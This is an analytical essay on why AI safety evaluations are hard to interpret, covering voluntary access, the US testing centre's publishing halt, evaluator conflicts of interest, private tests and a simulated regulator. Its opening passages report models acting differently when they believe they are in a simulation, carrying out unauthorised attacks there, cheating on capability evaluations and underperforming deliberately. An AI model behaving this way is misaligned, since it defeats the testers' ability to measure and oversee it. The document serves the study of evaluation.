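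A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse, as Claude Mythos 5 did. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This result overstates the danger in real use if Astra is better at recognising simulations and takes less care in them, but understates it if Astra recognises them and restrains itself. The finding matters either way, because a model that is careless whenever it believes nothing is real can do harm when it is mistaken.

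Models can also distort tests of ability. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. AISI found such cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's 2025 report also found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though it had no evidence of them trying this spontaneously. Because cheating raises scores and deliberate underperformance lowers them, evaluators can't assume that the errors all run in the same direction.

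### Missing results

Voluntary access determines which models appear in the record. Anyone can test an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Testing a closed model before release requires its developer's agreement, so the institutes cannot examine the closed models of companies that refuse. If careful companies are more likely to cooperate, the closed models tested will be safer on average than those the institutes cannot examine.

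In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't know what passing the government's tests would mean.

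Test results are also harder to interpret when a tester gets access late, as the EU did with Anthropic's Mythos. By then, the developer may have fixed problems that earlier testers found, so a good result may reflect the earlier testers' work more than the model as first released.

The American centre stopped publishing its research in June, and the Associated Press reported the halt in November. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order. The centre was expected to keep testing models for the government. In a letter in June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, and noted that the order assigned a classified process for measuring hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA.

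The halt wasn't complete, since the centre and AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, wrote in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. The centre's director lasted four days in April, his successor resigned in July, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

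The government has a reasonable case for withholding attack methods, since a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But a tester can still publish results, as AISI showed by reporting how long an attack took without explaining how it worked. If officials decide whether to publish after seeing the results, the public record may improve even though the models don't. The centre could avoid this by committing in advance to publish a short result for every model it tests, with a fixed delay for sensitive cases.

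### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Developers also hire private evaluators, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted these evaluators as a check on their companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports a warning from California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Evaluators had told her that they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in".

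A developer that chooses its own evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three firms each have an independent 50% chance of judging a model safe. A developer that consults all three has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one favourable report, and it can publish that one alone. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted.

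Evaluators can depend on developers for more than money. Hatheway notes that METR, a non-profit, receives access to models and computing credits from the companies it works with. Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they do need access, so they may face a milder version of the same pressure.

In 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and the other creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether evaluators should work inside the most advanced AI companies and what should count as an adequate audit. Standards and a registry could exclude auditors who are incompetent or have open conflicts of interest, but a registered auditor still has a reason to please the client that chooses and pays it.

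Siegel Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The audit experiment in Gujarat supports the idea, but plants there also lost the right to choose their auditors, so a pool that let developers keep choosing might not work as well. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have called for several groups to examine each model with the same access as the company's safety staff, which would at least make it possible to recheck results.

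Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. To detect this, an evaluator would have to check whether audits still found serious problems after they became mandatory and whether companies fixed them. Comparing the number of audits before and after the mandate would not reveal it.

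### Unseen tests and a simulated regulator

A developer can't tailor its fixes to a test it has never seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the American standards institute, announced a platform in July 2026 that would grade models on exclusive data. But if a model runs on its developer's computers, the questions pass through them, so a test may stay secret only until its first use. Testers can keep a large stock of questions and retire each batch after using it, provided they check that each new batch is as difficult as the last.

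Unseen tests can also measure something slightly different from the tests they replace. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this with a simulated market of six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four kinds of investor and funder, and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders. Each run lasted 40 rounds, with each round representing a month.

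The simulated regulator could see public information, such as test scores, incidents and news, but not the models' true capabilities or customers' satisfaction. It could take stronger action in steps, with a waiting period between steps. In an example run, the leading developer had a critical incident and immediately lost 36 percentage points of market share. The regulator ordered an audit of the developer five rounds later.

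The main experiment compared public tests with private ones. Private testing narrowed the gap between a model's score and customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. One of those three, a clinical reasoning test, was supposed to depend mainly on knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for general reasoning. The developers had worked more on general reasoning, so scores rose although customers were no better served.

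In runs that used fixed rules instead of language models, 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently. Keeping the tests private had little effect on what developers built. An evaluator who replaced public tests with private ones could therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

The simulation proves almost nothing about real agencies. Dave and colleagues chose how much each ability counted in each test and what would satisfy customers. When they started with a different set of tests, the gap for clinical reasoning no longer widened in the rule-based runs. The five-round delay comes from one run, and there was no matching run without an audit, so it can't show what the audit achieved. They suggest studying whether audits make developers keep voluntary safety promises, but haven't done so. They present their results as hypotheses and say that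 the simulation "predicts no real market". It does give real testers a reason to check whether a private test still measures the same abilities as the public one.

### Testing old and new models together

AISI could distinguish changes in the models from changes in its testers by having the same staff run the same tests on an old model and a new one. It would need to preserve the old model with its original filters, since many safeguards are outside the model.

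Repeating only old attacks would flatter the new model, because the developer may have blocked those particular attacks. A better comparison also includes attacks that the developer has never seen. Suppose testers get these results:

| | Attacks that succeed on the old model | Attacks that succeed on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the developer knows about | 60% | 5% |
| New attacks | 60% | 40% |

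The developer appears to have removed 92% of the problem judging by the known attacks, but only a third judging by the new ones. The difference is the improvement that came from fixes fitted to the known attacks. Testers should develop the new attacks on some other model, because attacks refined on the old model would tend to work better on the old model.

This comparison measures how much safeguards have improved, but not who improved them. To help establish that, a developer could give an independent body a dated list of its known weaknesses and planned fixes before AISI delivers its findings. If AISI then reports 40 weaknesses, 25 of them already on the list, the developer might fix those 25 and 11 of the others. In that case AISI's report added at most 11 fixes, though it may also have sped up some of the 25. The list would have to be specific, or the developer could claim to have planned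 every fix.

AISI could measure the effect of its reports more clearly by choosing at random which weaknesses to report first. It could report half at once and the rest a month later, then see how many of the second half the developer had fixed on its own in the meantime. If the developer fixed 18 of the 20 reported weaknesses and 8 of the 20 unreported ones, early reporting would have led to about 10 extra fixes in that month. But reporting one weakness may lead the developer to a similar unreported one, which would make AISI's effect look smaller. The method would also suit only minor weaknesses, because nobody should delay reporting a dangerous one for an experiment.

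### Comparing tests with behaviour in use

A good safety test should identify the models that later cause more trouble. To check this, an evaluator could record each model's test results before release, then compare them with the number of unauthorised actions the model takes per million runs in ordinary use. This would also help detect models that behave well only when they recognise a test, since their test results would be better than their later conduct.

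When developers fix the weaknesses that tests find, it becomes harder to judge the tests by how models behave after release. Suppose testers find serious weaknesses in two models and none in a third. If the developers fix both models before release, all three may behave equally well, and the tests will seem to have predicted nothing, even though they led to the fixes that made two of the models safer.

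Testers can avoid this mistake by retesting the final version after the fixes and using that result as the forecast. They should also record which weaknesses the developer left unfixed. If those lead to incidents while the fixed ones don't, the tests were probably finding real dangers. The developer usually holds most of the evidence about how a model behaves in use, so this comparison is possible only if someone else can search the same logs in the same way for every model.
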